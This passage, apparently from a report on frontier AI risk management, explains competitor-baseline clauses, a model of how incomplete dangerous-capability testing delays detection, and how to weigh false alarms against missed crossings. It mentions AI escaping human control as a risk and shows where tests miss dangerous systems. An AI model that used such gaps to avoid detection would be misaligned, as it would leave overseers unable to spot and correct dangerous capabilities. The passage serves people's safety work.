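The argument for these clauses is that restricting a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one. The restriction still disadvantages legitimate users and the company, which may lose customers to a less careful rival. Koessler and colleagues also think that thresholds should usually refer to the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyber attacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, they see less reason to subtract a baseline.

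Developers don't agree on what the baseline should include. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of frameworks, Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. Amazon's definition mentions internet search, published literature and community forums, and Amazon's study used a search engine. A model no better than its competitors could therefore provide no uplift over Meta's baseline but a large uplift over Amazon's. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models or only its competitors' models.

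The main objection is that each release can raise the baseline for the next, as it can in uplift trials. Here a company can also point to a rival's risky release to justify its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk across the industry may rise undetected. Koessler and colleagues add that the process might not need an actual release. If companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

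Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The clause's conditions make it stricter than a simple comparison with rivals. In a hypothetical case, a rival's safeguards stop half of all harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 99 percent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60 percent, they would still be more protective than the rival's. But an attacker can try both models. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the share of harmful requests that get through at least one of them would rise from 1 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50 percent, to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent. The condition on overall risk would rule out this change, although the condition on being more protective would not.

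If both companies' safeguards fail on exactly the same requests, however, relaxing OpenAI's adds no risk, because every request that gets through them would also get through the rival's. A company that wants to use the clause therefore needs to know how far the failures overlap. It would also have to measure overall risk from a fixed starting point. Otherwise, it could make a series of adjustments that each add too little risk to matter but together add a lot.

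A fixed limit on total risk, alongside the limit on each increase, would stop the drift, but it would put a careful company at a disadvantage unless its rivals accepted the same limit. That disadvantage is part of OpenAI's case for industry-wide thresholds. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September.

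### How gaps in testing delay detection

All of these rules assume that someone has run a test that can reveal the danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when testing is incomplete. The model places every danger on a single scale, y, and assumes that tests can be ordered by the severity of the danger they detect. It estimates an AI system's danger from the most severe test the system passes, where passing means showing the dangerous behavior.

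Let y<sub>t</sub> be the system's true level of danger at time t, and let r(y) be the sensitivity of testing at level y. A higher r means that testers are more likely to detect a danger of that severity if it is present. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y<sub>t</sub>

This is the probability that every test between ŷ and the true level fails to detect anything. If sensitivity is a constant k and the threshold is y∗, the probability of having detected a crossing is

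1 − exp(−k(y<sub>t</sub> − y∗))

This is close to zero right after a crossing and grows as the system moves further past the threshold. The estimate also lags the true level by about 1/k on average, once the system is well above the bottom of the scale.

In the paper's example, danger rises by one unit per time step, the threshold is at 5 and the scale ends at 10. The results correspond to sensitivities of 2 for good testing and 0.5 for weaker testing:

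| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weaker throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Good up to level 6, then very limited | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weaker up to level 6, then very limited | 41% | 1.27 steps |

Very limited testing means a sensitivity of 0.1. With weaker testing, a lack of severe tests makes missing the crossing five times as likely, but the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps. The average falls only because it excludes undetected crossings, and the missing tests are the ones that would have caught crossings late. An institute that judged its testing by how quickly it found past crossings could therefore think it was improving while it missed more of them.

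If the threshold lies above the level where testing becomes very limited, the chance of missing the crossing can exceed 80 percent. Testing only for the most severe dangers doesn't solve the problem, because testers then can't see a system approaching the threshold and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests for dangers near the current estimate and tests for more severe ones. They also warn that competition can reduce spending on new tests. Existing tests would keep working for a while, so the estimate could look reliable until systems became more dangerous than the tests could detect.

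The model assumes that tests never give false positives, which makes the most severe test passed a safe lower bound, but real tests can give them. If a harmless system takes 20 severe tests and each has a 2 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 33 percent. Testers can reduce this by repeating any test that a system passes. The single scale is another simplification, since a system may be very dangerous in cybersecurity and harmless in biology. Bova and colleagues also did not estimate r for any real set of tests, so a developer can use the model to compare ways of allocating tests but not to predict how late its own detection will be.

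### The cost of each mistake

Treating a safe model as dangerous has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged restricting Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. A false alarm can increase harm if the restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers. Monitoring also costs money, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. False alarms may also lead staff to stop taking warnings seriously. Bova and colleagues worry that people facing a deadline will dismiss an early warning as a false positive and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

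Missing a crossing can cost much more, because the developer can't undo an attack that has already happened or add safeguards to published weights.

If a false alarm costs F and a missed crossing costs M, the expected cost of acting on a model that has crossed with probability P is (1 − P)F, and the expected cost of not acting is PM. Acting is cheaper when

P > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $200 million and a missed crossing costs $10 billion, the developer should act when the probability of a crossing is above 2 percent. If a missed crossing costs only $1 billion, the cut-off rises to 17 percent. Estimates of expected harm can easily differ by a factor of ten, so the cut-off won't be precise. But in both cases the developer should act well before a crossing becomes more likely than not.

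The usual 5 percent significance level doesn't take these costs into account. To see what that means, consider a simplified version of one comparison in Amazon's study, with 45 people using the model, 90 people without it and scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer must act if the true gain is at least 10 points. The table shows how often it would act under three rules, treating the estimates as normally distributed:

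| True gain | Estimate is at least 10 and significant after correction for 30 tests | Estimate is at least 10 | Data can't rule out a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 5 points | 4% | 9% | 61% |
| 10 points | 34% | 50% | 95% |
| 15 points | 83% | 91% | Over 99% |

The last rule uses a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit. Acting is a false alarm in the first two rows, and failing to act is a missed crossing in the last two. With groups this small, an estimate needs to be about 11.5 points to be significant after the correction, so also requiring a 10-point gain doesn't exclude any more results.

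Suppose the developer thinks gains of 5 and 15 points are equally likely. The precautionary rule then has a lower expected harm than the strictest rule if a missed crossing is more than about three and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed crossing is likely to be that much worse for weapons that could kill many people, but this is less certain for a model whose main use is finding and fixing software flaws. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the strictest rule has the lower expected harm, because the precautionary rule causes so many false alarms.

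The developer can also pay for a larger study to reduce false alarms. With four times as many people in each group, the precautionary rule would falsely flag 14 percent of models with a true gain of 5 points, down from 61 percent, and would still flag 95 percent of models with a true gain of exactly 10 points.
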